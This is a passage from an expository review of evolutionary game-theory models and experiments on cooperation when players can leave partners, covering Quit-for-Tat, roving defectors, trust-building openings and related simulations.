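The two sides agree that very mobile defectors can exploit cooperators. Ferrière and Michod tested whether defectors could re-invade an established Tit-for-Tat population. Defectors with very high or very low mobility succeeded, while those about as mobile as the residents failed. More mobile residents could resist a wider range of defectors. Dugatkin and Wilson modeled stationary cooperators facing far-ranging defectors, which is therefore about the worst case for cooperation in both kinds of model.

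Later simulations show that local movement can help cooperators even without retaliation. *Does mobility decrease cooperation?*, by Vainstein, Silva and Arenzon, simulates players who have no memory and either always cooperate or always defect. The players occupy some of the squares on a 100-by-100 grid, play their nearest neighbours, copy the most successful one, and may step into an adjacent empty square. Because they step regardless of what their neighbours have just done, the results apply more to cheats who wander than to Rovers, who leave deliberately after each defection.

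With 70% of the squares occupied and no movement, about 20% of the players cooperated in the end. The share was higher when players had a small chance of moving each round, but cooperation died out when that chance exceeded about a third. In nearly empty grids, any movement eliminated cooperation, because defectors could reach small clusters of cooperators that had survived in isolation.

Whether mobility helped cooperators could also depend on the order of events. Those results come from a version in which players copied their neighbours before they moved. When Vainstein and colleagues had them move first, cooperation benefited over a wider range of conditions, and at some densities more movement turned a population of defectors into one of cooperators. In one run, two cooperators next to each other replaced all the defectors around them. The researchers explain that a cooperator who has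 just exchanged benefits with its neighbours gains by moving away from them before scores are compared.

Burgess and colleagues measured how much mobile defectors reduce the number of cooperators in a population that survives them. They put one defector among 49,999 cooperators and let all of them drift at random through a square. Players at the same spot played single rounds and had no memory of earlier ones. The defector's descendants spread outwards in a ring and left scattered clusters of cooperators behind it, with defectors following them. Neither type died out over 5,000 generations, but cooperators averaged about 82,000, roughly a quarter of the 336,000 or so when there were no defectors.

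*Collective Chasing Behavior between Cooperators and Defectors in the Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma* (Ichinose, Saito and Suzuki, 2013) simulates players on a grid whose cooperativeness and mobility evolve together. Mobility might help cooperators escape and form clusters, or help defectors catch them. In the simulations, cooperation survived while defectors kept chasing cooperators, who kept moving away.

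## What happens when Quit-for-Tat meets Roving?

A Rover does well when every stranger cooperates and badly when most strangers are other Rovers, so its success depends on how many Rovers the population already contains.

### Why a lone Rover always gets in

As long as new partners are quick to find, a lone Rover can invade any population whose members all cooperate with strangers. The Rover earns b in every round, while the residents average at most b − c.

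The residents' rules for later rounds make no difference, because the Rover never reaches a second round with anyone. So no equilibrium has all players cooperating from the first round. Graser and colleagues call this the most important earlier finding on games with an option to leave.

The argument applies only when a Rover first arrives and all its partners are cooperators. As Rovers multiply, they start to meet one another far more often than expected from their share of the population.

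### How the matching pool fills with Rovers

The simplest example has two kinds of player, Quit-for-Tat and Rover, in a very large population. Outside causes end a partnership with probability 1 − δ after each round, and every player without a partner finds one immediately. Let x be the share of Quit-for-Tat players in the matching pool.

A Rover draws a new partner from the pool every round. The partner cooperates with probability x, in which case the Rover earns b. Otherwise both defect and the Rover earns nothing, so it averages xb per round.

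A Quit-for-Tat player draws from the same pool but keeps the good partners. With probability x the partner also plays Quit-for-Tat, and the two cooperate for 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average. With probability 1 − x the partner is a Rover, and the partnership lasts one round and costs c. Dividing the expected points by the expected rounds gives the Quit-for-Tat player's average per round:

[x(b − c)/(1 − δ) − (1 − x)c] / [x/(1 − δ) + (1 − x)].

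Graser and colleagues derive the general formula, which works for any finite mix of strategies. It assumes that the pairings have settled into a steady state, which is reasonable if strategies spread slowly compared with how fast players change partners.

The two strategies earn the same when this average equals xb. Multiplying out, and writing r for the ratio c/b, leaves

x² − (1 − r)x + r(1 − δ)/δ = 0.

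The equation has real solutions only if δ is at least 4r/(1 + r)². With b = 3 and c = 1, the minimum δ is 0.75, which means an average of four rounds between cooperators. If δ is lower, Rovers earn more than Quit-for-Tat players in every mix of the two strategies, and Quit-for-Tat dies out.

At δ = 0.9, when cooperating pairs last ten rounds on average, the two solutions are x = 0.61 and x = 0.06. These are shares of the pool, and the population as a whole looks very different because Quit-for-Tat players spend most of their time in lasting pairs. If p is the Quit-for-Tat share of the population, then

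p/(1 − p) = x[1 + xδ/(1 − δ)]/(1 − x).

The term in square brackets is the average length of a Quit-for-Tat player's partnerships, including those with Rovers. At x = 0.61 it is about 6.4 rounds, while a Rover's partnerships always last one round. The population is therefore 91% Quit-for-Tat and 9% Rovers, although Rovers make up 39% of the players looking for a partner. Both strategies earn about 1.82 points a round, compared with 2 if everybody cooperated. At any moment about 85% of pairs consist of two cooperators, 11% are mixed and 4% consist of two Rovers.

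### Why the mix is stable

The next table shows how the two strategies do at other mixes, still with b = 3, c = 1 and δ = 0.9. Assortment, as Graser and colleagues measure it, is the chance that a Quit-for-Tat player's partner in a given round is another Quit-for-Tat player, minus the chance that a Rover's partner is a Quit-for-Tat player.

| Quit-for-Tat share of population | Quit-for-Tat share of pool | Assortment | Quit-for-Tat points per round | Rover points per round |
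|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.24 | −0.15 | 0.11 |
| 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.52 | 1.28 | 0.72 |
| 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 1.67 | 1.33 |
| 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.33 | 1.82 | 1.82 |
| 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.24 | 1.89 | 2.15 |
| 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.08 | 1.97 | 2.74 |

If half the population are Rovers, only a quarter of the pool cooperates, and a Rover earns little more than half as much as a Quit-for-Tat player. Quit-for-Tat therefore spreads until it reaches 91% of the population. If it goes further, say to 95%, the pool has so many cooperators that Rovers earn more than Quit-for-Tat players, and Rovers increase. Rovers limit their own spread, because each extra Rover makes the pool worse for the others.

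The other balance point, at 9%, is unstable. If the share of Quit-for-Tat players is slightly above 9%, it rises to 91%, and if it is slightly below, it falls to zero. A single Quit-for-Tat player among Rovers loses a point every round and never finds a partner worth keeping, so it can't spread in a population of Rovers.

The assortment column explains both balance points. A Quit-for-Tat player loses c every round, a Rover loses nothing, and each gets b whenever its partner cooperates. Quit-for-Tat therefore earns more exactly when assortment is greater than c/b, which is a third here. Leaving produces the most assortment when the two types are equally common. If Rovers are very rare, almost everyone in the pool is a cooperator, so a Rover meets cooperators nearly as often as a Quit-for-Tat player does. If Quit-for-Tat players are very rare, they hardly ever meet one another. Assortment falls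 below a third in both cases, and Rovers gain.

Izquierdo and colleagues compare the pool of available partners to money under Gresham's law, by which people spend their worn notes and keep the good ones. Unreliable partners keep returning to the pool, while reliable ones mostly stay paired.

### How long partnerships have to last

Let L be the average length of a partnership between two cooperators, which is 1/(1 − δ). Combining the equations for x and p gives a simpler condition for the population shares at which the strategies earn the same:

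p(1 − p) = bc/[(b − c)²(L − 1)].

The two solutions always add up to one. Longer partnerships move them apart, so Quit-for-Tat needs a smaller share of the population to spread, and fewer Rovers survive. With b = 3 and c = 1, if partnerships last six rounds, Quit-for-Tat needs 18% of the population to spread and ends up with 82%. If they last 50 rounds, it needs 2% and ends up with 98%.

Even then, Rovers remain in the pool. As partnerships get longer, the Quit-for-Tat share of the pool rises only towards 1 − c/b, which is two thirds here. A player who becomes single in a population that is 98% cooperative still has about a one-in-three chance of meeting a Rover next.

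The product p(1 − p) can never exceed a quarter, which sets the shortest partnership that can support any cooperation:

L = [(b + c)/(b − c)]².

Under forced play, Tit-for-Tat resists staying defectors once partnerships average b/(b − c) rounds. The next table compares the two requirements. Its last column applies the condition from Izquierdo and colleagues. In their model, players die at random and a partnership ends when either partner dies, so individuals must live longer than partnerships last.

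| Benefit divided by cost | Rounds needed by Tit-for-Tat, fixed partners | Rounds needed by Quit-for-Tat, free to leave | Average lifetime needed, in rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.25 | 2.25 | 3.9 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 4 | 7.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 9 | 17.5 |
| 1.5 | 3 | 25 | 49.5 |

When cooperation is very profitable, the freedom to leave does cooperators little harm. When the benefit is only one and a half times the cost, partnerships must last about eight times as long as under forced play, because Rovers lose less from a poor pool and cooperators need many good rounds to make up for each bad one. Cooperators also need a larger initial share of the population. With partnerships of six rounds and b = 3, Tit-for-Tat needs 10% of the population to overcome staying defectors, while Quit-for-Tat needs 18% to overcome Rovers.

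### What each strategy does to the others

Other strategies also affect the outcome, some more than they first seem to. Each cell in the table below gives the points the row player can expect from a whole partnership, with the average number of rounds in brackets. The payoffs are b = 3 and c = 1, and δ = 0.9. The unconditional cooperator always cooperates and never leaves.

| Player | With Quit-for-Tat | With Rover | With staying defector | With Tit-for-Tat | With unconditional cooperator |
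|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Quit-for-Tat** | 20 (10) | −1 (1) | −1 (1) | 20 (10) | 20 (10) |
| **Rover** | 3 (1) | 0 (1) | 0 (1) | 3 (1) | 3 (1) |
| **Staying defector** | 3 (1) | 0 (1) | 0 (10) | 3 (10) | 30 (10) |
| **Tit-for-Tat** | 20 (10) | −1 (1) | −1 (10) | 20 (10) | 20 (10) |
| **Unconditional cooperator** | 20 (10) | −1 (1) | −10 (10) | 20 (10) | 20 (10) |

Quit-for-Tat, Tit-for-Tat and unconditional cooperation all do equally well against a Rover. Each loses one point in one round, because the Rover then leaves whatever its partner does. A population of unconditional cooperators and Rovers would therefore sort itself as the earlier one did, through the Rovers' departures alone, and would balance at the same 91%.

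That balance would break down if a defector arrived who stays as long as the victim cooperates, a type Izquierdo and colleagues call DSL. Such a defector would get 3 points a round from an unconditional cooperator. In that mix it would average about 2.8 points a round, against the Rovers' 1.8. Quit-for-Tat players leave after the first defection, which forces a DSL player back to the pool every round. DSL then behaves exactly like Rover, so the balance between Quit-for-Tat and Rover doesn't change. Quit-for-Tat's readiness to leave therefore protects cooperators mainly from defectors who would otherwise stay.

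Staying defectors also do worse than Rovers once they are common enough to meet each other. This is partly because two Rovers part after one round and try again, while two staying defectors remain together for ten rounds and earn nothing. If all the defectors in the δ = 0.9 example were staying defectors, they would make up less than 1% of the population at the stable mix, compared with 9% for Rovers.

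Tit-for-Tat has a similar problem. If a defector stays, Tit-for-Tat stays too, for an average of nine more rounds of mutual defection. In the stable mix, where the average player earns 1.82 points a round, a Tit-for-Tat player gives up about 16 points by not leaving.

Izquierdo and colleagues study eight strategies, each of which either always cooperates or always defects. They prove that, for cooperators and defectors alike, no rule for leaving does better than staying with cooperators and leaving defectors. Cooperators who leave other cooperators do worse than Rovers, because they change partners just as often and earn less with each partner by cooperating. After ruling out such cases, the researchers find that only Quit-for-Tat, Rover and DSL can be present in a partly cooperative equilibrium.

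### How the published models compare

Before that proof, Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Vega-Redondo had tried a larger set of 18 strategies in *The option to leave* (2010). *Conditional Dissociation. Cyp+By* describes each player in that model as carrying three "genes". The first determines whether the player cooperates or defects with a new partner. The second determines what the player does after the partner cooperates: cooperate, defect or leave. The third determines which of those the player does after the partner defects. The set includes Tit-for-Tat and Quit-for-Tat, which differ only in the third gene.

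Each player has a fixed chance of dying in every round, and a newcomer replaces each player who dies. The newcomer usually copies the rule of a player from the current round, chosen with probability proportional to payoff, but occasionally picks one of the 18 rules at random. Newcomers, widowed players and players from broken partnerships then pair up at random.

Populations in these simulations ended up with either almost no cooperation or partial cooperation, depending mainly on how long players lived. In the partly cooperative populations, Quit-for-Tat coexisted with defectors, and Tit-for-Tat and other conditional rules survived only in small numbers. This matters for the two-strategy calculation because Tit-for-Tat was available from the start and could have replaced Quit-for-Tat.

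In the 2014 model, players could not change their behaviour within a partnership, so any cooperation had to come from leaving. Its payoffs, T = 4, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, are those of the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, plus one point each, which does not change the equilibrium. The conditions also agree. Izquierdo and colleagues require the square of the survival probability, which is the chance that both partners survive a round, to be at least 0.75.

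Their formula predicts that 86% of pairs will cooperate when players live for 20 rounds on average. This is close to the 85% in the example above because partnerships between cooperators then last slightly more than ten rounds. In simulations with 400 players, where 5% of newcomers had random strategies, cooperation in the cooperative state averaged only 68%. Mutation keeps adding players who do badly, such as cooperators who leave other cooperators, while the formula assumes that such newcomers are vanishingly rare.

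Each set of simulations had eight runs, each starting with the whole population using a different one of the eight strategies. With an average lifetime of five rounds, cooperation almost vanished in all eight runs. With 50 rounds, all eight reached a lasting cooperative state. With 20 rounds, they went to one state or the other and sometimes switched between them.

Using equations for the average behaviour of a large population, Izquierdo and colleagues then located the lifetimes at which the outcome changes:

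| Share of newcomers with a random strategy | Cooperation possible from a lifetime of | Cooperation reached from any start at a lifetime of |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9 rounds | 38 rounds |
| 1% | 8 rounds | 182 rounds |
| 0.1% | 8 rounds | more than 1,000 rounds |

The first threshold is close to the calculated minimum of 7.5 rounds and barely depends on mutation, while the second depends on it heavily. A population of defectors can become cooperative only if mutation supplies enough Quit-for-Tat players to pass the unstable balance point, which was 9% in the example with ten-round partnerships. Longer lives lower that point, so when mutants are rare, lives must be very long. Leaving is therefore sufficient to sustain existing cooperation at moderate lifetimes, but starting cooperation among defectors also requires either much longer lives or a steady supply of new cooperators.

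One of the eight runs at a lifetime of 50 rounds began with only unconditional cooperators and went as the table of pairings suggests. DSL defectors exploited the cooperators and spread quickly. The cooperators died out, the defectors ran short of partners who would tolerate defection, and Quit-for-Tat players took over. A population can therefore go through a period of widespread defection before it reaches the cooperative state.

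Izquierdo and colleagues also tested whether their results depend on instant re-pairing. In one version, a player without a partner had a 50% chance of finding one in each round and earned the payoff of mutual defection while waiting. Cooperation then appeared at shorter lifetimes, and a larger share of the pairs that did play cooperated. Waiting hurts defectors most because they lose their partners most often. A 50% chance means an average wait of one round. For that wait, the formula for mobile defectors in the previous section implies that cooperators can keep Rovers out entirely once partnerships last more than three rounds.

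The mix is more vulnerable to new kinds of strategy. Izquierdo and colleagues point out that it stops being stable if newcomers can defect in the first round with a new partner, stay if the partner also defected and stayed, and cooperate from then on. Such a player earns as much as a Rover against everyone else and more against its own kind, which is the basis of trust-building.

Defectors and conditional cooperators can coexist without a pool of strangers. In Khodarinova and Webb's game, players who leave live alone, and the two types form a stable mix for some payoffs.

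### A test with students

Zhang and colleagues built and tested nearly the same model as the two-strategy example. Their defectors are of the DSL type, so they behave just as Rovers do among Quit-for-Tat players. Zhang and colleagues find that cooperators and defectors can coexist when the chance of an outside break-up is below (b − c)²/(b + c)², which is the same condition as δ > 4r/(1 + r)². At b = 3, c = 1 and δ = 5/6, they predict that 82% of players will cooperate, and the formula for p gives the same figure.

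In their experiment, 264 students at Beijing Normal University played anonymously on computers for money. In one group, partners stayed together unless the computer separated them, which had a one in six chance of happening after each round. A second group changed partners every round. In the other three groups, the computer separated pairs with the same one in six chance, but either partner could also choose to leave after any round.

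Over the first 60 rounds, students who could leave their partners cooperated 56% of the time, compared with 72% for students with fixed partners and 32% for those with a new partner every round. Between the first and last ten rounds, cooperation rose from 64% to 80% with fixed partners and fell from 39% to 28% among those who always changed. Where students could leave, it barely changed, from 56% to 58%, which Zhang and colleagues take as a sign of stable coexistence.

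About 85% of the students who could leave were significantly more likely to do so after a defection than after cooperation, but they left far less reliably than players do in the model. Cooperators paired with a defector left only 33% of the time, and 43% of defectors left when both had defected. Some defectors did rove. Of those who had just defected on a cooperator, 35% left, compared with only 6% of cooperators paired with another cooperator.

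Zhang and colleagues explain the gap between 56% and the predicted 82% by these lasting partnerships with defectors, and by students who answered defection with defection instead of leaving. They still conclude that leaving defectors is enough by itself to maintain coexistence, which their theory supports more clearly than their experiment does. Students ended 10% of the partnerships in which both had cooperated, and with the computer's one in six chance of ending a partnership added, a cooperating pair lasted about four rounds. That is the minimum at which the model allows any cooperation, and it assumes that defectors always lose their partners immediately, whereas 44% of mixed pairs in the experiment chose to continue.

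If the students had been fixed cooperators and fixed defectors who separated at these rates, the defectors would have earned more in every possible mix, and cooperation should have declined. Instead, it held steady for 60 rounds. Students who answered defection with defection probably helped, because they made it less profitable for a defector to stay with a victim, as Tit-for-Tat does under forced play.

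## How can cooperators make roving unprofitable?

Rovers survive alongside Quit-for-Tat players because a Quit-for-Tat player treats a stranger as well as an old partner, so a Rover loses nothing by leaving. Cooperators can change this by making the early rounds of a partnership worth less than the later ones. Anyone who cheats and moves on then has to go through the less valuable early rounds again.

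### Defecting first and cooperating later

Cooperators can make roving unprofitable by starting every partnership with defection. Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara (2008), in *Voluntarily Separable Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, study players who defect for the first T rounds with any new partner and cooperate from then on. During those T rounds, called the trust-building phase, a player stays only if both partners have just defected. Afterwards, the player stays only if both have just cooperated. When T = 0, this strategy is Quit-for-Tat.

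In this model, partners learn nothing about each other during the phase, despite its name, because a cheat defects in the opening rounds like everybody else. The phase only lowers the payoff from starting again with a new partner.

Graser and colleagues consider whether one player could do better with a different strategy when everyone else uses this one. Leaving during the opening only leads to another opening. Cooperating during it lowers the player's payoff by c and drives the partner away. Leaving a partner who cooperates means repeating the opening for no gain. The only remaining candidate is a Rover who waits out the T rounds, defects on a partner who has started to cooperate, and then leaves.

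In the donation game, mutual defection pays 0, so the residents earn b − c only after the opening. A share δ^T of all their rounds falls there, which gives them an average of δ^T(b − c) a round. The waiting Rover collects b only if the pair survives the opening, which has probability δ^T, and its partnerships last 1 + δ + … + δ^T rounds on average. The residents do at least as well when

(b − c)(1 + δ + … + δ^T) ≥ b, or equivalently (b − c)(1 − δ^(T+1)) ≥ b(1 − δ).

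Subtracting b − c from both sides of the first version shows where the deterrent comes from:

(b − c)(δ + δ² + … + δ^T) ≥ c.

The Rover gains c by defecting, then spends the next T rounds in mutual defection with a new partner instead of earning b − c per round with the old one. The powers of δ account for the chance that the old partnership would have ended anyway. After T rounds the new pair also cooperates, so the Rover loses nothing more. The same comparison applies if the Rover cooperates for a while before defecting, so waiting does not help it.

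For T = 0 the left side is zero, so Quit-for-Tat alone cannot keep Rovers out. For T = 1 the condition is δ ≥ c/(b − c). As T grows without limit, the condition approaches δ ≥ c/b, the threshold for Tit-for-Tat with fixed partners. With b = 3 and c = 1, one opening round is enough if δ is at least 0.5, and two are enough if δ is at least 0.37. No number of opening rounds is enough if δ is one third or less.

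Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara state the condition for general payoffs, with δ as the chance that one player survives a round, so a pair survives with probability δ². Graser and colleagues translate it into the donation game to get the condition above. They add that if T opening rounds are too few, every equilibrium starts with at least T + 1 rounds of defection. If T rounds are more than enough, the strategy is neutrally stable.

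At b = 3, c = 1 and δ = 0.9, one opening round is enough to make roving unprofitable. The residents average 1.80 points a round, while a Rover that stays for the second round before leaving averages 1.42. A Rover that leaves after the first round, as it would among Quit-for-Tat players, earns nothing.

### Is it better to tolerate some Rovers?

Those 1.80 points are slightly less than the 1.82 that everyone earns in the stable mix of Quit-for-Tat and Rover. A population that shuts Rovers out completely can therefore earn less than one that includes some. The next table makes the same comparison for other benefits, with c = 1 and δ = 0.9.

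| Benefit b | Shortest opening that keeps Rovers out | Points per round with that opening | Points per round in the mix | Points per round if all cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 round | 3.60 | 3.86 | 4.00 |
| 3 | 1 round | 1.80 | 1.82 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 2 rounds | 0.81 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| 1.5 | 3 rounds | 0.36 | No stable mix | 0.50 |

An opening round reduces the payoff of every new pair, while in a mix of cooperators and Rovers, a cooperator loses only on meeting a Rover. The mix earns more than a population with one opening round when δ is greater than √(bc)/(b − c). With b = 3 and c = 1, δ must be above 0.87, which means partnerships must last more than about seven and a half rounds on average. If the benefit is less than about 2.6 times the cost, no value of δ is high enough.

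Fujiwara-Greve, Okuno-Fujiwara and Suzuki (2015), in *Efficiency may improve when defectors exist*, reach the same conclusion for general payoffs. They find that when the gain from defecting is relatively small, a mix of cooperators who leave after a betrayal and defectors who always leave is more efficient than any equilibrium made up of trust-building strategies.

Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara show that players who cooperate at once can also coexist with players who aren't Rovers but defect for one round before cooperating. In their numerical example, a player earns 55 points from mutual cooperation, 60 from defecting on a cooperator, 0 from mutual defection and −1 from being cheated. Nearly nine in ten players in the matching pool cooperate at once, and the average is about 54 points a round, compared with just under 50 if everyone started with a round of defection. Adding players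 who start with longer and longer runs of defection raises the average further. These players exploit those who defect for only one round and so reduce their earnings, and the balance returns only when a larger share of the pool cooperates at once.

Players with one opening round can still invade the mix of Quit-for-Tat and Rover, because they do as well as Rovers against everyone else and better with each other. At b = 3 and δ = 0.9, two of them earn 2 points a round for an average of nine rounds after their opening, while a Rover returns to a pool worth 1.82 a round. The newcomers therefore displace the Rovers. They also earn more than Quit-for-Tat players in any mix of the two, so they eventually replace the whole population, and the average payoff falls to 1.80.

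Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara (2016), in *Diverse Behavior Patterns in a Symmetric Society with Voluntary Partnerships*, call this kind of entry a secret handshake and accept that the mix is not neutrally stable. They argue that newcomers are unlikely to be so uniform, because some of the players who stay after a round of mutual defection will do so in order to cheat in the next one. In the example, the handshake no longer benefits newcomers if fewer than 61% of those who stay go on to cooperate, which is the same as the share of cooperators in the pool. The mix can therefore last if new strategies arise through random variation, but a coordinated group of newcomers can overturn it.

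### A price on every new partnership

The simplest barrier of all is a fixed cost. Suppose each player pays k whenever a partnership begins, and everyone plays Quit-for-Tat. A resident starts a new partnership every 1/(1 − δ) rounds and averages b − c − (1 − δ)k. A lone Rover starts one every round and averages b − k. The Rover earns less when

k > c/δ.

A Rover that cheats and leaves saves c now but loses k in the next round. If it had cooperated and stayed, it would have lost k then only if the partnership had broken up for outside reasons. At δ = 0.9 and c = 1, k has to be just above 1.11 points to make roving unprofitable. The residents lose k once in ten rounds on average, which leaves them with 1.89 points a round.

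Ghosh and Ray (2023), in *The Social Equilibrium of Relational Arrangements*, prove that when players know nothing of a stranger's past, no common rule for partnerships can give them an average payoff above b − c/δ in the donation game, which is 1.89 here. A cheat who leaves can expect the same average as anyone else starting afresh, so if that average rose above 1.89, an established cooperator would gain more by defecting and starting again than by staying. Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara derive the same limit. In a full round of mutual defection each player loses b − c = 2 points, more than the 1.11 needed to deter defection, so the trust-building population stays below the limit.

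Travel between patches, which limited the defectors in Dugatkin and Wilson's model, can make roving less profitable, and so can unemployment. In the economists Carl Shapiro and Joseph Stiglitz's 1984 theory of wages, workers put in effort partly because they may not find another job quickly if they lose theirs. In the example, cooperators can keep Rovers out if a player without a partner has more than a 37% chance of finding nobody in any given round. At exactly 37%, the residents again average 1.89.

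Carmichael and MacLeod (1997) studied gifts between new partners. Ghosh and Ray give engagement rings and lavish business dinners as examples, and explain that such gifts must be worth less to the receiver than to the giver. If two strangers each give up 2 points to provide a present worth 2 points to the other, both come out even, and a Rover can do this every round without loss. If each present is worth only 0.8 points to the receiver, each player loses 1.2 points, which is enough to make roving unprofitable.

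Prejudice can have the same effect. Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara describe a model by Eeckhout (2006) in which strangers use an irrelevant trait, such as skin colour, to decide whether to cooperate at once. A player who leaves a partner then risks a new match that starts without cooperation. Ghosh and Ray likewise note that networks based on ethnicity or caste make new partnerships harder to form, which helps to discourage cheating in existing ones.

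### Starting small

If players can choose how much to cooperate, they do not need to waste a whole round. Suppose partners can play the donation game at any scale up to full, so that cooperating at half scale costs c/2 and gives b/2. New partners play their first round at a fraction s of full scale and all later rounds at full scale.

An established cooperator who defects gains c. In the next round, if the old partnership would have survived, the player earns s(b − c) with a stranger instead of b − c. Defecting does not pay if

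δ(1 − s)(b − c) ≥ c.

With b = 3, c = 1 and δ = 0.9, this holds when s is at most 0.44. Defecting in the small first round is also unprofitable, because it gains only 0.44 points and loses 1. The residents average 1.89 points a round, so this norm reaches the ceiling without gifts or delays. Ghosh and Ray prove that this is generally possible. Their quickest efficient path starts with a period of no cooperation, if one is needed, followed by one round at an intermediate level and then permanent full cooperation.

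Lending in poorer countries often follows this pattern. Ghosh and Ray cite a study by Aleem of moneylenders in the Chambar district of Pakistan, who gave new clients small "testing" loans. Interest rates within the district ranged from 80 to 200 percent. Research in Thailand, Vietnam and Madagascar found that terms improved the longer a business relationship lasted. When political violence disrupted supplies in Kenya, rose exporters cut promised deliveries less for long-standing clients than for newer ones.

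This evidence fits the idea that old partnerships are worth more than new ones, but it does not show that lenders start small to deter borrowers from moving on. A lender who didn't know whom to trust would also make a small loan first.

### Why would a pair not skip the costly start?

All these barriers help the population as a whole, but each new pair would do better without one. In the population with one opening round, at b = 3 and δ = 0.9, two strangers who agreed to cooperate immediately would each gain 2 points. Neither would have any reason to cheat the other, since cheating gains 1 point but leads to an opening round with a new partner, an expected loss of 1.8 points. Every pair could reason this way, but if they all skipped the opening round, a cheat would lose nothing by starting again, and a rover would get 3 points a round. Pairs could drop gifts and small beginnings for the same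 reason.

Kranton (1996), in *The Formation of Cooperative Relationships*, described the problem in terms of a "bond", a reduced payoff at the start of a partnership. Two new partners may prefer to skip the bond while everyone else still demands it. Ghosh and Ray made the more general point that a norm can be safe against any one person who breaks it and still fail when two people break it together.

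The force of the objection depends on whether strangers can make such an agreement. In the evolutionary models they cannot. A player who cooperates in the first round with a trust-builder loses c, and the partner leaves. Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara also consider newcomers who greet a partner with a new signal, shorten the opening if the partner returns it, and otherwise behave like everyone else. These newcomers can displace an opening that is longer than necessary. But the shortest stable opening survives, because the analysis includes only newcomers whose arrangement would still deter cheats after they arrived. Ghosh and Ray's pairs, by contrast, may take a shortcut that works for them even if it would fail once everybody took it.

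*Cooperation in Community Interaction Without Information Flows* (Ghosh and Ray, 1996) answers the objection by adding myopic players, who care only about the present, always defect, and can't be recognised in advance. Patient players then have their own reason to be careful with strangers, because any stranger may be myopic.

The donation game with adjustable scale illustrates this. Let π be the share of patient players in the matching pool, with b = 3, c = 1 and δ = 0.9. Patient partners who get through the first round cooperate fully afterwards. In the first round, they choose the scale that is best for the pair among those at which neither prefers to cheat. Cheating is more tempting in the first round than later because the partner may be myopic, in which case there is no future together to lose.

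If half the pool is patient, two patient strangers can safely start at full scale, because the impatient half makes returning to the pool unattractive enough to deter cheating. If 70% is patient, they have to start at 89% of full scale. Neither wants to start higher, because each would then expect the other to cheat, so the caution that protects the whole population is now also in the pair's own interest.

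The answer fails if there are too few myopic players. Once patient players make up more than about 79% of the pool, pairs start on such good terms that a new partnership is worth more than 1.89 points a round. Established cooperators would then do better by cheating and starting again, so cooperation breaks down. However, myopic players return to the pool after every round, so they can fill the required 21% of it while making up only about 3% of the population. Ghosh and Ray's 2023 paper proves that, as long as there are enough myopic players for cooperation to exist, letting each pair do what suits it best does not lower the payoff that the best norm can reach.

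Ghosh and Ray also found in 1996 that increasing the number of patient players can destroy cooperation, while making those players more patient can help sustain it. In the example, turning myopic players into patient ones can push the patient share of the pool past the 79% limit. Raising δ, the weight patient players put on future payoffs, to 0.95 increases that limit to 81%.

Other economists reached similar answers. Kranton found that new partners are no longer tempted to skip the bond if they are uncertain enough about how much the other values the future. *Starting small and renegotiation* (Watson, 1999) models two partners who are unsure of each other and jointly set the stakes of their relationship. Under a strong condition on how they may renegotiate, starting small is the only equilibrium that remains.

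In their 2016 paper, Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara raise a different doubt, whether a very large society with little information would ever settle on a common opening. They prefer the mix of cooperators and defectors partly because it needs no such agreement. Pairs in the mix also have no opening to skip, since its cooperators cooperate from the first round. The Rovers in the pool make finding a new partner risky, as myopic players do in Ghosh and Ray's model, but they are there because roving earns the same payoff as cooperating.

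Cooperators would lose less to these barriers if they had a little information about strangers. In *Voluntarily Separable Prisoner's Dilemma with Reference Letters*, players who have reached the cooperative stage can write a letter for their partner to show the next one. Nobody can verify its contents, but having a letter is enough to shorten the opening phase that new partners need before they cooperate.

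## Does the freedom to leave raise or lower cooperation overall?

The freedom to leave raised cooperation in simulations by Graser and colleagues, although there is a reason to expect the opposite. When partners can leave, cooperators must either accept lower payoffs at the start of each partnership to keep Rovers out, or cooperate at once and live with some Rovers. With fixed partners they can avoid both, because Tit-for-Tat can sustain cooperation from the first round.

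### The same simulation with and without leaving

The players in these simulations are small programs called finite state automata. In each state, a program either cooperates, defects or leaves. It starts every partnership in its first state, and the partner's last move determines which state comes next. Quit-for-Tat needs two states. It cooperates in the first, and if the partner defects, it moves to the second and leaves. A Rover defects in its first state and leaves in its second, whatever the partner did. No program can leave in its first state, so everyone plays at least one round with each new partner.

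A program with enough states can approximate any strategy as closely as desired, and random mutations can eventually produce any program. This largely answers Axelrod's objection that the results of earlier simulations depended on which rival strategies the researchers chose.

Each population had 100 players, who played the donation game and found new partners in a matching pool of strangers. From time to time a copy of one player replaced another, and players who had earned more in the latest round were more likely to be copied. One program mutated for about every 250 replacements. A mutation could change several parts of a program at once, because reaching a better strategy from the existing ones sometimes took several changes.

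Graser and colleagues ran two versions of their model. In one, programs could cooperate, defect or leave. In the other they could only cooperate or defect, as in the ordinary repeated game with fixed partners. They compared the two across 2,448 combinations of benefit (1 to 6 times the cost) and δ (0.01 to 0.95). Cooperation was at least as high with leaving in every combination, and 42% higher on average.

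That figure is a relative increase, not a difference in percentage points, and Graser and colleagues warn against attaching deeper meaning to it. It depends on their choice to stop at b = 6. The gap would have been larger if they had stopped at 5 and somewhat smaller if they had gone on to 7. The average also includes many combinations with δ below c/b, where neither version has a cooperative equilibrium. The finding that leaving never lowered cooperation does not depend on the range, and their discussion paper reports the same pattern under several other mutation procedures. Players in the model also replace partners immediately and without penalty, which favours Rovers, so the result does not depend on a penalty for searching.

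The result seems to conflict with the finding that Quit-for-Tat needs longer partnerships than Tit-for-Tat, but that finding concerns players who cooperate with strangers immediately. The programs could also evolve a trust-building phase, which can remove the need for longer partnerships.

Players still lose something in the opening rounds, and populations may not settle on the shortest opening that works. Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026), in *Convergence of Replicator Dynamics in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Restarts*, found that openings longer than the best one attract populations from a wider range of starting mixes of strategies. But average cooperation depends on both how much a population cooperates once it has settled and how much of the time it cooperates at all.

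### Why no cooperative population lasts

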